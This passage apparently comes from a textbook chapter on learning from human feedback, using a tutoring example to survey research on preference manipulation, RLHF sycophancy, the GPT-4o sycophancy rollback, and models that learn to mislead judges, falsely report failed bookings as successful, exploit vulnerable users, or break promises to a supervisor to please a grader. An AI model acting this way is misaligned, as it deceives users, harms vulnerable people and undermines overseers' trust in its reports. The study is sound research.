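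The tutor also can't gain anything within a session if it receives only a final score, because the score arrives after the last decision. It can use the score if the same student comes back. After two hints, a score of 4 or 0 identifies the student's type, and the next session is worth 3.2 on average.

### When the agent changes the person

So far, the tutor has had to discover what the student is like. It may also change the student. Let h stand for the part of the person that affects their rewards, such as their tastes, beliefs or mood. The full state is then (s,h), and both parts can depend on what the agent does:

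V*(s,h) = max_a [ r̄(s,h,a) + γ Σ_(s',h') P(s',h'|s,h,a) V*(s',h') ]

If the agent can observe h, the problem is another ordinary MDP; otherwise the agent needs a belief about h, as with the hidden types. The best policy may be one that nobody wanted, although the mathematics is no harder than before.

Suppose that a student who sees a solution comes to rely on solutions for the rest of the session, and then rewards a solution with 2 and a hint with 0. The first solution earns 1, because the student is not yet reliant, and the second earns 2. Two solutions therefore earn 3, more than the 2.4 for two hints, so the tutor that maximizes return makes the student reliant. By the student's initial standards, this session is worth only 2.0.

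In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this problem with a model they call a dynamic reward MDP. In this model, the person has a "cognitive state", which includes anything that affects how the person evaluates an action, and the AI's actions can change that state. They point out that adding this state does not settle which version of the person should judge the AI.

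In one example, a recommender system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob hates the first one, which earns −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates later ones at 100. Over three or more steps, a system that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them gets the highest total by converting him. Reinforcement-learning recommender systems usually optimise this kind of sum, since they count clicks, which reflect the user's preferences at the time.

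Using Bob's original preferences throughout would prevent the conversion, but if he already believes in conspiracies when the designers record his preferences, the system will act to keep him that way. Scoring by initial preferences can even lead an AI to change the person. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his initial ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one, even though he then rates each step at −10.

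A shorter planning horizon helps in some cases. The tutor that looks only one problem ahead gives a hint, because making the student reliant doesn't increase the tutor's reward until the next problem. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for the case where the agent can permanently move a person from one set of preferences to another. If the long-run average reward after the change is higher than the best average without it, a long enough horizon makes the change optimal. A shorter horizon makes things worse when influence raises reward immediately but lowers it later, as when clickbait gets a click now but makes users distrust the recommendations.

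### Whose standards should count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for people whose preferences can change. The table shows how these objectives apply to the tutoring example with reliance, assuming that students would keep their original standards without the tutor and that going without tutoring is worth 0 under either standard.

| Objective | Standards that score each step | Tutor's choice | Main cost |
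|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | the student's at that moment | solutions | often pays the agent to change people |
| Final reward | the student's at the end | solutions | ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | the student's at the start | hints | locks in early preferences, and may still change people |
| Natural shifts reward | those the student would have had without the tutor | hints | gives up on helping people improve their preferences, and may still change people |
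| Constrained real-time reward | the student's at that moment, with any influence on them forbidden | hints | may leave the agent with little or nothing to do |
| Myopic reward | the student's at that moment, ignoring later steps | hints | plans badly and still permits clickbait |
| Privileged reward | one standard that the designers select | depends on the standard | somebody must decide which standard is correct |
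| ParetoUD | every standard the student could come to have | hints, solutions or one of each | often permits only inaction |

Carroll and colleagues propose ParetoUD, which has two conditions. First, the policy must be at least as good as having no AI under every standard the person could come to have. Second, no other policy that meets the first condition may be better under one standard without being worse under another. The criterion is too strict in Bob's case, where only doing nothing qualifies, and too permissive in the tutoring example. There, two hints are worth 2.4 by the original standard and 0 by the reliant one, while two solutions are worth 2 and 4. Both policies qualify, as does giving one hint and one solution, so the designers still have to choose.

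These small examples prove that each objective can fail, but they do not show how often it would in practice. They also assume that the designers know exactly how people change. Carroll and colleagues think this strengthens their conclusion, because choosing an objective remains difficult even with full knowledge.

Avoiding all influence doesn't suit a tutor, whose purpose is to change students. A student who learns to enjoy hard problems has changed as much as one who learns to depend on solutions, and the same numbers in the model could represent both changes. Designers need some view of which changes are good, and they can't get it from the reward distribution.

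### Language models trained on people's ratings

A planner that uses a fixed R^H(r|s,a) doesn't search for ways to change people, because its model doesn't contain any. Training on real ratings, by contrast, reinforces whatever raised the ratings, even if the designers hadn't thought of it. Most of the evidence on the effects of such training comes from large language models.

The simplest effect is that models learn sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when the users are wrong. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses how a small bias among raters can become a large one in the model. Training usually balances reward against staying close to the original model. In the idealised case, it multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(βr), where r is the response's reward and β is the strength of the optimisation, then rescales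 the results to sum to 1.

Suppose a student insists on a wrong answer and the untrained tutor agrees half the time. Raters give agreeing a mean reward of 1.2 and correcting the student a mean reward of 1. The tutor then agrees 55% of the time with β = 1 and 88% with β = 10. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest change to the policy that prevents any increase in agreement, which amounts to subtracting a penalty, here 0.2, from the reward for agreeing. They did not test this method, and it requires a reliable way to detect agreement during training.

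They measured how often reward models, which learn to predict people's preferences, score agreeing with the user above correcting them. For each of many factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, they generated 64 responses that agreed and 64 that corrected the user. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. When they generated several responses and kept the one with the highest score, sycophancy rose with the number of responses on these questions and fell on the others. Across all the questions, a version of the model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback was more sycophantic than the version trained without it.

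ChatGPT had this problem in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind it at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this reward probably contributed, but it changed several things at once and cannot isolate the effect. Before the launch, some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but users in a small trial seemed to like it. The results OpenAI considered included these users' thumbs-up ratings, and a trial that uses the same signal as the training is unlikely to reveal flaws in that signal. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after finishing its release.

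Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, isolated the effect of such a reward at Meta. They trained a reward model to predict which replies users would mark with a heart, then trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight given to this prediction. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the version with the most weight received 28% more hearts than the one with none. Users mark only about one reply in a thousand, so this is roughly 280 more hearts per million replies, while the helpfulness score fell by 16%.

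The chatbot had also started saying goodbye. Users often give a heart at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. The share of replies with the word rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the most heavily trained version sometimes repeated farewells turn after turn. Each heart rewards a single reply, so the training did not account for the fact that a farewell might end the conversation early. Han and colleagues found no such repetition in a version with a third of the weight, which still gained 9.7% more hearts and lost only 4% in helpfulness.

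Models can also earn good ratings by misleading people about what they have done. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people between 3 and 10 minutes to judge whether answers were correct. After standard training on human preferences, models were better at convincing the judges but no better at the tasks. The judges' approval rate for wrong answers rose by 24.1% on a question-answering test and 18.3% on a programming test. This is strong evidence because the judges were real people and nobody had trained the models to deceive them. Judges with more time might have caught more errors.

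Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the model had to book a trip with a tool that always failed, and users could not see the failure. The model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In another, it acted as a therapist to users who wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and some of them rewarded it for encouraging them. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage them, while giving the others appropriate advice.

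The model infers a person's type and picks the action that type will reward, just as the tutor does. The tutor's inference benefits the student because a reward of 2 means the hint helped, whereas the vulnerable users rewarded advice that harmed them.

Attempts to fix the problem had mixed results. When Williams and colleagues used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded but learned to talk users out of travelling. Adding safety data did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, though it improved scores on standard safety tests. These experiments show that a chatbot can learn to identify and exploit vulnerable users if the conversation reveals their vulnerability, but they cannot establish how many real users would reward a chatbot for harming them.

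### Models that follow the grader

In all these cases, the model may have learned habits that earn high ratings, or it may have learned to work out what the grader wants and do that. The two are hard to tell apart, because a model that serves its developers and one that serves the grader behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for reward-seeking by changing what models believed about the grader. The grader was an automated program, so the study is about pleasing a grader, not manipulating a person. They used saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents, such as memos and news articles, describing a grader that rewards finishing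 the task at any cost and company leaders who insist on honesty. For a second copy, the documents swapped the two preferences.

Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish its programming task only by breaking the promise. The late version of o3 broke it 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version had already broken its promise about 87% of the time before reading any documents, so the documents changed its behavior mainly when they described a grader that rewards honesty.

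Højmark and colleagues also tested preferences with no moral content, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the influence of the grader's preference grew during training, while results for conflicts between users and company leaders changed comparatively little. The growth was clear in two of the four main sets and mixed in the other two. None of the other explanations they examined, such as later versions absorbing the documents better, fully accounted for the results. Since these versions had no safety training, we can't infer from the percentages how the released o3 behaves.

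For such a model, the choice of R^H matters more than how the model behaves in tests. A tutor that gives hints because its grader likes them will stop once it predicts that the grader will no longer like them, regardless of the effect on students.

### Correcting for what evaluators believe

Researchers in scalable oversight look for ways to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot fully check. One proposal is to model what the evaluator thinks happened and use that to interpret the feedback. Even misleading good ratings then become useful, because they still carry information about what the person values. In a well-known early case, evaluators watching a video praised a simulated robot hand for grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball. They were wrong about what the hand had done, but their praise still showed that they wanted it to grasp the ball.

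*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* develops this idea mathematically. It describes each trajectory ξ by a list of features, with strengths λ_i(ξ), and assumes that the person attaches a fixed value R_i to each feature. The true return is

G(ξ) = Σ_i λ_i(ξ) R_i

The evaluator sees only an observation o, such as a video or a summary, and believes that the features have strengths ε_i(o). Their feedback is therefore

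G_O(o) = Σ_i ε_i(o) R_i

Designers who know the evaluator's beliefs can solve the second equation for the values R_i and substitute them into the first. Suppose a teacher reads summaries of tutoring sessions and cares about whether the student learned the method and whether the session was pleasant. The teacher gives the first session 3, believing it achieved both, and gives the second 1, believing it was only pleasant. So pleasantness is worth 1 and learning is worth 2. If the first session was pleasant but the student learned nothing, its true return is 1, and the designers should train the tutor on 1 instead of 3.

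If the teacher had believed that every session had both features, the designers would know only that the two values add up to 3. They could not determine the true return of a session with just one of the features. This ambiguity disappears if an evaluator's beliefs vary enough across observations to cover every combination of features that can occur.

Nobody has a complete list of the features a person cares about, let alone an exact model of their beliefs. The paper proves that a less precise model is sufficient if it can represent every return and feedback function that the true model allows and leaves no ambiguity of its own. It suggests building such models from the internal representations of large AI models but doesn't test this.

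Even a perfect belief model would correct only ratings based on mistakes about what happened, such as those from users who wrongly think their flight is booked. It would not correct the high rating from a student who has come to rely on solutions, because that student already knows exactly what the tutor did.

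## Learning from feedback at every step

The tutor in the previous section was given the rate at which students reward hints. Suppose instead that its designers don't know the human reward distribution, but someone watches the tutor and presses a "good" or "bad" button after each action. The tutor can then learn from this feedback during a session. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* compares such a person to a sports coach, whose feedback helps athletes even if the coach can't perform the skill as well as they can.

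The designers must still decide what a press of the button means. Between about 2001 and 2017, researchers developed four main interpretations and tested them mostly on simple games and robots.

| Interpretation | What praise for a hint means | Typical method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | the tutor has earned something it should collect more of | ordinary reinforcement learning |
| Prediction target | hints in this state tend to earn praise | TAMER |
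| Noisy label | a hint is probably the right action | Advise |
| Relative judgement | the hint was better than what this tutor usually does | COACH |

### Feedback as reward

The simplest approach puts the person's signal where the reward normally goes. It assumes that each signal is a draw from a fixed distribution R^H(r|s,a), as in the HMDP, and that the person wants the agent to maximise the discounted sum. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, then keeps an estimate Q(s,a) of each action value and adjusts it after every step:

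Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + β [r^H + γ max_a' Q(s',a') − Q(s,a)]

Here β is a step size between 0 and 1. If the assumptions hold and the tutor keeps trying every action, the randomness in the rewards has no lasting effect, because many small steps average over the draws.

Starting in 2001, Isbell and colleagues used human rewards to teach an agent in a text-based online social world, and Thomaz and Breazeal later did so in a simulated cooking task. Other researchers added human feedback to the environmental reward. In *FRESH*, Xiao, Lu and colleagues (2020) asked a person to mark actions and states in recorded video games as good or bad, or to say that they could not tell. Neural networks learned to predict these marks. The agent then received an extra reward when it took the predicted best action and the networks agreed closely enough. In the Atari game Bowling, the agent averaged about 180 points,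 compared with about 150 for a human expert.

The main weakness of this approach is that people praise too much. Knox and Stone (2014) collected the evidence in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*. In Thomaz and Breazeal's experiment, 69.8% of rewards were positive, and 16 of the 18 trainers gave more praise than criticism even in the first quarter of training, when agents usually do worst. In two other experiments, 45 of 46 trainers gave more positive than negative reward in total, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of these trainers were teaching agents that could not clear ten lines in a game of Tetris.

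Too much praise can keep an agent from ever finishing an episode if it is able to delay the end. Suppose the tutor has a third option, an encouraging remark that always earns 0.5 and leaves the student on the same problem. At the second problem, a hint earns 1.2 on average and ends the session. Repeating the remark forever gives a return of 0.5/(1 − γ), which exceeds 1.2 once γ is above about 0.58 and reaches 50 when γ = 0.99. A tutor that maximises return would then never end the session, even if students sincerely liked each remark.

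Knox and Stone call this the "positive circuits" problem, because the agent circles through states that earn praise instead of reaching its goal. The problem was already familiar from reward shaping, in which designers add extra rewards to speed up learning. Extra rewards are guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged only if they have the form γΦ(s') − Φ(s), where Φ is some function of the state. With γ = 1, rewards of this form sum to zero over any loop, but praise from a person usually doesn't.

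### Feedback as a target to predict

In 2009, Knox and Stone introduced TAMER, which avoids the problem by ignoring future rewards. It assumes that a person who praises an action has already considered where it leads. The agent therefore only needs to predict the person's signal h and choose the action with the highest prediction. In its simplest form, with a separate prediction R̂(s,a) for every state and action, the update is

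R̂(s,a) ← R̂(s,a) + β [h − R̂(s,a)]

This is Q-learning with γ = 0. In the example with encouraging remarks, the predictions approach 1.2 for a hint, 1 for a solution and 0.5 for a remark, so the tutor gives hints and the session ends.

People need time to react, so TAMER divides each signal among the recent actions that the person may have had in mind. In a later maze experiment, Knox and Stone assumed delays of 0.15 to 0.4 seconds. Their method also gives recent signals more weight, in case the person's standards change during training.

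TAMER does not assume any particular shape for the feedback distribution, because it estimates only the mean. But the estimate can be wrong for a long time. If the tutor has given five hints, there is a 32% chance that their average reward is below 1, which makes solutions look better than hints. After 25 hints, the chance is still 15%. A tutor that always picks the highest prediction may then stop giving hints and never collect the data that would correct its mistake.

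To test the effect of the discount factor, Knox and Stone reused models of the rewards given by 19 people in an earlier study. These people had trained a simulated car to climb a hill by rocking back and forth between two hills. New agents learned from each model with different values of γ. Task performance was the worst possible for all 19 models with γ = 1, and for 18 with γ = 0.99. Even so, for every model, the agents collected more predicted human reward per episode with γ = 1 than with γ = 0. The five agents that Knox and Stone inspected were stuck in loops.

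Those trainers had been teaching short-sighted agents and might have rewarded far-sighted ones differently. So in a second experiment, 42 online workers trained a simulated robot to find water in a small maze, each with one of five discount factors (γ). Success again fell as γ rose, and the difference between γ = 0 and γ = 1 was large (p = 0.0006). The trainers did adapt, as most of those with a γ of 0.99 or 1 gave more punishment than reward, and one with γ = 0.9 complained that the robot responded only to punishment. Even so, 86.6% of all trainers gave a positive total reward for at least one loop through the maze.

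If a robot considers only immediate rewards, the trainer has to teach it every action separately. Rewarding it only for reaching the water doesn't teach it how to get there. A robot that plans ahead can work out the route, and can find another if the first is blocked.

Knox and Stone recovered some of this ability by sending the robot back to the start when it reached the water and letting the same stream of rewards continue. Reaching the goal then no longer cut off future praise, and the robots did well with every discount factor below 1. Similarly, if a new student arrives after each tutoring session, hints earn 1.2 per step indefinitely, so a remark worth 0.5 is no longer the better choice.

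When agents mainly updated their estimates for nearby states, as most practical algorithms do, the remedy worked less well and the trainers' generosity caused problems again.

### Feedback as a noisy label

In *Policy Shaping* (2013), Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues treated feedback as a judgment of an action rather than an amount. In their method, Advise, the person knows the right action and labels each choice "right" or "wrong", but each label is correct only with probability C. The person may also say nothing, and silence gives no information about the action.

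Suppose an action has received k "right" labels and j "wrong" ones. If the action is good, the probability of these labels is proportional to C^k (1−C)^j. If it is bad, the probability is proportional to (1−C)^k C^j. With even odds at the start, Bayes' rule gives

P(good) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1−C)^Δ)

where Δ = k − j. With C = 0.8 and two more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, the probability is 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94. It is the same for two "right" labels and no "wrong" ones as for twelve and ten, because each disagreeing pair cancels out.

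If only one action in each state can be right, labels for one action are also evidence about the others. Advise weights each action by C raised to its own Δ, times (1−C) raised to the sum of the other actions' Δs. If C is 0.8 and Δ is 2 for hints and 1 for solutions, the weights are 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.128 for hints and 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.032 for solutions, so the tutor gives a hint with probability 0.8.

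Advise multiplies these probabilities by those the agent has learned from the environmental reward, then rescales them to sum to 1. If the tutor has learned from its own experience a probability of 0.3 for hints, the combined probability is 0.24/(0.24 + 0.14), or about 0.63. The person's labels therefore matter most while the agent is unsure.

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise with a simulated teacher on small versions of the games Pac-Man and Frogger. When the teacher labelled every action correctly, Advise outperformed learning without feedback by a much larger margin than three other methods did. When the teacher labelled half the actions and was right 80% of the time, Advise still did best in Frogger, but two of the other methods did better in Pac-Man. The simulated teacher's errors were independent, so the tests could not measure how well Advise performs with the persistent errors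 that real people make.

Such errors make Advise overconfident. If a teacher wrongly believes that hints suit this problem, asking again produces the same wrong answer, so ten "right" labels from this teacher contain no more information than one. If each teacher has an 80% chance of holding the correct opinion and always repeats it, the probability that hints are good is still 0.8 after ten "right" labels, but Advise would put the chance of error at about one in a million. Advise is also overconfident when labels are only partly dependent. If the second label copies the first half the time and is otherwise a fresh judgement, two "right" labels imply a probability of 0.86, but Advise would calculate 0.94.

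Labels also leave out how much better one action is than another. Suppose a successful hint earned 3 but succeeded only 40% of the time. Its mean reward would still be 1.2, so a tutor that maximises the mean should give hints. But if students label a hint "right" only when it helps them, they will label most hints "wrong", and with enough labels Advise will show solutions instead.

Advise counts labels separately for each state, which is impractical when an agent rarely sees the same state twice. *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces* (Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz) replaces the counts with a neural network that treats an action's true quality as a hidden variable behind the labels. In simulations, this method matched or beat the alternatives on average.

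### Praise for actions that are nearly right

People often praise an action that is good enough. He, Chen and An (2020), in *Learning Behaviors with Uncertain Human Feedback*, modelled this by making praise less likely as an action gets further from the person's favourite, a*. They also allowed for silence, which may mean that the person is confused or finds the action merely acceptable. The probabilities of praise and criticism are

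P(praise) = μ₊ e^(−(a − a*)²/2σ²)

P(criticism) = μ₋ [1 − (1 − ε) e^(−(a − a*)²/2σ²)]

and silence has the remaining probability. The constants μ₊ and μ₋ are the highest probabilities of praise and criticism, σ determines how quickly praise falls off, and ε is a small number that leaves some chance of criticism for the best action. Suppose someone adjusts a lamp, with μ₊ = 0.9, μ₋ = 0.5, σ = 1 and ε = 0.01:

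| Distance from the preferred level | Praise | Criticism | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 0.5% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 55% | 20% | 25% |
| 2 | 12% | 43% | 45% |

Silence from this person is mild evidence that the light is wrong, and it would be stronger evidence from someone who rarely criticises anything. The algorithm therefore has to learn the person's habits and preferences at the same time. It first finds the favourite action in each state that best explains all the feedback so far, averaging over possible values of μ₊ and μ₋. It then adjusts σ to match how quickly the observed feedback changes with distance, and repeats both steps as new feedback arrives.

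He and colleagues ran two experiments with 40 people each. In the first, participants trained a virtual dog to run to the spot where a rat was most likely to appear. With the new method, the dog caught more rats, needed fewer steps and ended closer to the best policy than with two alternatives. One alternative counted praise as +1 and criticism as −1, and the other assumed that people praise only the best action. The task suited the model unusually well, because the dog's chance of catching a rat also fell with distance along a bell curve.

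The second experiment is more convincing, since the participants were judging their own comfort. A system learned which of ten light levels they preferred for reading, watching videos and talking. It needed an average of 6.0 steps per situation, compared with 8.2 for the method that assumes people praise only the best action and 14.7 for simple scoring. It was even faster than letting participants set the light themselves, which took 7.9 steps. People who found the light too bright tended to choose a very dark level next and then had to adjust it back up.

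In simulations, the method also did better than both alternatives when the feedback probabilities didn't follow a bell curve, as long as the best action was still the most likely to receive praise and the least likely to receive criticism. But the model needs a meaningful distance between actions, which exists between light levels but not between a hint and a full solution. The model also treats every signal as independent once the person's habits are known, so repeated mistakes make it overconfident too.

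### The number of labels needed

These experiments don't show how many labels are enough in general. In *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning* (2022), Kong and Yang proved an upper limit on the number needed when a person gives random yes-or-no answers. In their model, the person calls action a in state s good with probability f(s,a). The true reward is 1 if this probability is above 1/2 and 0 otherwise. The probability must differ from 1/2 by more than some margin m for every state and action.

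The margin m, the distance between the approval rate and 50%, determines how many labels are needed to settle a single case. A majority vote among n independent labels is wrong with probability at most e^(−2nm²). Bringing this bound below 5% takes 17 labels if people approve of an action 80% of the time, and 150 if they approve 60% of the time.

Asking this often about every state and action would be far too expensive. Kong and Yang's agent first explores without any reward. It then looks through its records for the cases on which the remaining plausible versions of f disagree most, and asks a person about those. Finally, it fits a model to the answers and plans with the resulting rewards. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of questions is at most of order

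H × dim² / m²

where H is the number of steps in an episode and dim measures the complexity of the possible functions f. For a linear model, dim is roughly the number of features.

The limit does not depend on how close to optimal the final policy has to be, because the true reward can only be 0 or 1. Once the estimate of f is on the correct side of 1/2, the reward is exactly right and more labels can't improve it. The agent still has to explore longer to find a better policy, but it can do that without more human feedback.

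Kong and Yang's simulations fit the theory. Their method needed about 70 questions to get within 0.02 of the best policy, while a version that did not choose its questions needed about 200. With a fixed number of questions, the average error fell from 0.05 to 0.005 as the margin rose from 0.02 to 0.1. No people took part in the simulations, and the theory assumes that answers are independent.

The theory also aims to recover the majority view, whereas the HMDP uses the mean reward. Suppose 60% of students approve of hints and 95% approve of solutions. Kong and Yang's model assigns both actions a reward of 1 because most students approve of each, so the tutor has no reason to prefer either. In the HMDP, the mean rewards are 0.6 and 0.95, so the tutor should show solutions. Using the majority view makes sense if disagreement comes from error, but it discards information if students really differ.

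### Feedback relative to the current policy

All the methods so far assume that the agent's current behaviour does not affect how a person judges an action. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested this assumption with a virtual dog. They told participants that the dog was bad, alright or good at walking to a target without crossing a forbidden area. The dog then made two runs that matched this description. On its third run, it took the same safe but roundabout route whichever description they had given.

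Participants rated every step on a scale from −50 to 50. They gave the first step of the third run an average of 9.8 if the dog had been bad before, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good. The step was identical in all three cases, so a fixed distribution R^H(r|s,a) cannot explain the difference.

COACH, the method that MacGlashan and colleagues developed in response, treats feedback as an estimate of the action's advantage, Q^π(s,a) − V^π(s). If θ stands for the adjustable parameters of the policy and f for the feedback, the update is

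θ ← θ + β f ∇ log π(a|s)

Moving θ along the gradient ∇ log π(a|s) makes action a more likely. Praise moves θ in this direction, criticism moves it in the opposite direction, making the action less likely, and silence leaves it unchanged. If the feedback equals the advantage on average, the policy converges to a local optimum, where no small change would improve it.

Advantage explains why trainers often give less praise as an agent improves. A tutor that gives hints 10% of the time earns an average of 1.02 per problem, so a hint has an advantage of 1.2 − 1.02 = 0.18. Once the tutor gives hints 90% of the time, the average is 1.18 and the advantage is only 0.02. COACH then correctly makes smaller changes. TAMER may instead lower its prediction for hints as the praise fades, and a poor action that earned praise early on may then have a higher prediction and replace them. MacGlashan and colleagues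 saw TAMER unlearn good behaviour in this way when they trained a robot.

COACH also works when trainers are generous with praise. Adding the same amount to the feedback for every action in a state does not change the average update, because the policy's probabilities always sum to 1, so the extra pushes towards different actions cancel out. COACH does not add up future praise, so the agent gains nothing by going in circles to collect more of it.

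Timing is harder because the robot made a decision every 33 milliseconds, while people typically react 0.2 to 0.8 seconds late, which is 6 to 24 decisions later. COACH therefore applies each feedback signal to the action a fixed number of steps back and spreads part of it over earlier actions. MacGlashan and colleagues used this version to teach the robot five behaviours.

The dog experiment shows that feedback depends on the policy, but the feedback only partly matches the advantage function. A dog that always takes the roundabout route neither gains nor loses by taking it again, so the advantage is 0. Participants gave that dog feedback of −18.3. They may have been comparing its route with the best one, or punishing a lack of progress. COACH can go wrong when people judge against a standard other than the agent's current policy, especially if the standard differs between actions. If people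 react only to the immediate result, COACH is as short-sighted as TAMER.

Because feedback depends on the policy, if designers fit a model to reactions to an early version of the tutor, it might not describe reactions to a later version.

### Noise in the policy gradient

COACH belongs to a family of policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly instead of first estimating the value of each action. The oldest, REINFORCE, replaces the trainer's judgement with the return that followed the action. After each session, it calculates

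ĝ = Σ_t ∇ log π(a_t|s_t) × G_t

where G_t is the discounted sum of rewards from step t onwards. The average of ĝ over many sessions estimates how the expected return changes with θ.

Suppose each human reward is the mean r̄(s,a) plus noise e that averages zero for every state and action. The noise adds terms of the form ∇ log π(a|s) × e to the policy gradient estimate, and these terms also average zero. The noise therefore leaves the estimate unbiased (correct on average) but makes it more variable.

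Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, put a limit on the extra variance. If the noise is independent with variance σ² at every step, K sessions of H steps give

Var(ĝ) ≤ Var(ĝ without noise) + σ² H W² / (K (1 − γ)²)

where W² is the expected value of the largest squared gradient ∇ log π in a session. Running more sessions reduces the extra variance, while long sessions and a γ close to 1 increase it.

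For example, suppose a session has a single problem, the tutor gives a hint or a solution with equal probability, and θ is the log-odds of a hint. The gradient ∇ log π is then 0.5 for a hint and −0.5 for a solution. If every hint earned exactly its mean reward of 1.2, ĝ would be 0.6 after a hint and −0.5 after a solution, with an average of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.55. With the actual rewards, ĝ is 1 after a successful hint, 0 after a failed one and −0.5 after a solution. The average is still 0.05, but the randomness in the rewards raises the standard deviation to 0.65.

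Both standard deviations are large compared with the signal of 0.05. The tutor would need 484 sessions without noise, or 676 with it, to bring the error of the average down to half the signal. Most of the difficulty in this example comes from the tutor's random choices rather than the students' random reactions.

The estimate also stays correct for students with fixed tastes, as long as each session has a new student and the tutor cannot see their type. But with fixed tastes, the noise in a two-problem session adds 0.60 to the variance of ĝ, compared with 0.36 if the draws are independent. If the same student takes part in every session, more sessions only improve the estimate for that student.

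Errors that favour one action, however, can change what the tutor learns. Suppose students overrate solutions by 0.3 because they enjoy reading them. The average of ĝ falls from 0.05 to −0.025, so the tutor learns to show solutions. Timor and colleagues prove that averaging over more sessions does not reduce this error.

Overrating hints and solutions by the same amount would do no harm here, because every session has the same length. When the agent can prolong an episode, even the same small bonus for every action rewards delay. This explains why generous feedback doesn't harm COACH but made Knox and Stone's far-sighted agents move in loops.

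### Careful labels or many labels

Designers can often pay for better feedback, for example by giving raters more time. Timor and colleagues asked whether a fixed budget should go towards a few accurate labels or many noisy ones. If labelling one session costs c, a budget B pays for B/c sessions. Substituting this for K in the formula above shows that the limit on the extra variance is proportional to

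c × σ²(c)

where σ²(c) is the noise variance at that price. The best price makes this product as small as possible.

Suppose a quick rating costs 1 and has a noise variance of 0.96, while a careful one costs 3 and has a variance of 0.24. The products of cost and variance are 0.96 and 0.72, so careful ratings are better. If careful ratings only halved the variance, their product would be 1.44 and quick ones would be better. In general, careful ratings are worth their higher price if they reduce the variance by a larger factor than they raise the price. Averaging several independent ratings of the same session reduces the variance and raises the price by the same factor, so the product doesn't change.

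The answer changes when some of the noise cannot be removed. For example, if hints help some students and not others, students will disagree however much care is taken. Timor and colleagues show that the cheapest labels are then best if the rest of the variance falls in proportion to the price.

Their rule counts only the variance that noise adds, but running fewer sessions also increases the variance from the tutor's own choices. In the one-problem example, a budget of 300 covers 300 quick ratings or 100 careful ones. If the noise affects only hints, the total variance of the averaged gradient is 0.0014 with quick ratings and 0.0033 with careful ones, so quick ratings are better even though the rule favors careful ones. The difference would be smaller if running a session were itself expensive, because the budget would then cover fewer extra sessions. Careful ratings are preferable if quick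 ones are biased, since collecting more ratings doesn't remove bias.

### Corrupted labels

Some wrong labels are deliberate. A student who wants the answers might mark good hints as bad, and a competitor might tamper with a tutor's ratings. Random errors can fall on any case, but an attacker can choose the cases that matter most. Under Advise with C = 0.8, two "right" labels give a hint a 94% chance of being the right action. Flipping one label lowers that chance to 50%, and flipping both lowers it to 6%.

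Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, studied such attacks on an agent that maximises its average return over the worst fraction α of episodes. After each episode, a person says whether it was better than a fixed reference episode. An attacker sees the answer and may flip it, up to F times in K episodes. When the agent knows the transition probabilities, its total shortfall compared with the best policy is at most of order

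(d/κ) √(K/α) + dF/(κα)

again ignoring logarithmic factors. Here d is the number of features in the reward model, and κ measures how strongly the person's answers respond to differences in reward.

The first term comes from ordinary noise. It grows with the square root of K, so the shortfall per episode shrinks towards zero as the agent learns. The second term comes from the attack, and it also becomes negligible per episode if F is fixed. But if the attacker can flip a constant share of the labels, F grows in proportion to K. The limit then no longer guarantees that the agent will ever reach the best policy, whereas the same share of random errors would only slow it down.

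An attack does more harm when the agent focuses on its worst episodes. With α = 0.2, the noise term is 2.2 times as large as for an agent that maximises the ordinary average, and the attack term is 5 times as large. The agent has to judge its policy by a small share of episodes, and an attacker can concentrate on those.

Ni and Lai's method limits the damage by giving less weight to a label when the agent has little information about the features involved, since a false label would change its estimates most there. The method sets the weight before receiving the label, so the attacker cannot influence the weight by choosing the label. Designers must supply an upper limit on the number of flipped labels, which they would rarely know in practice.

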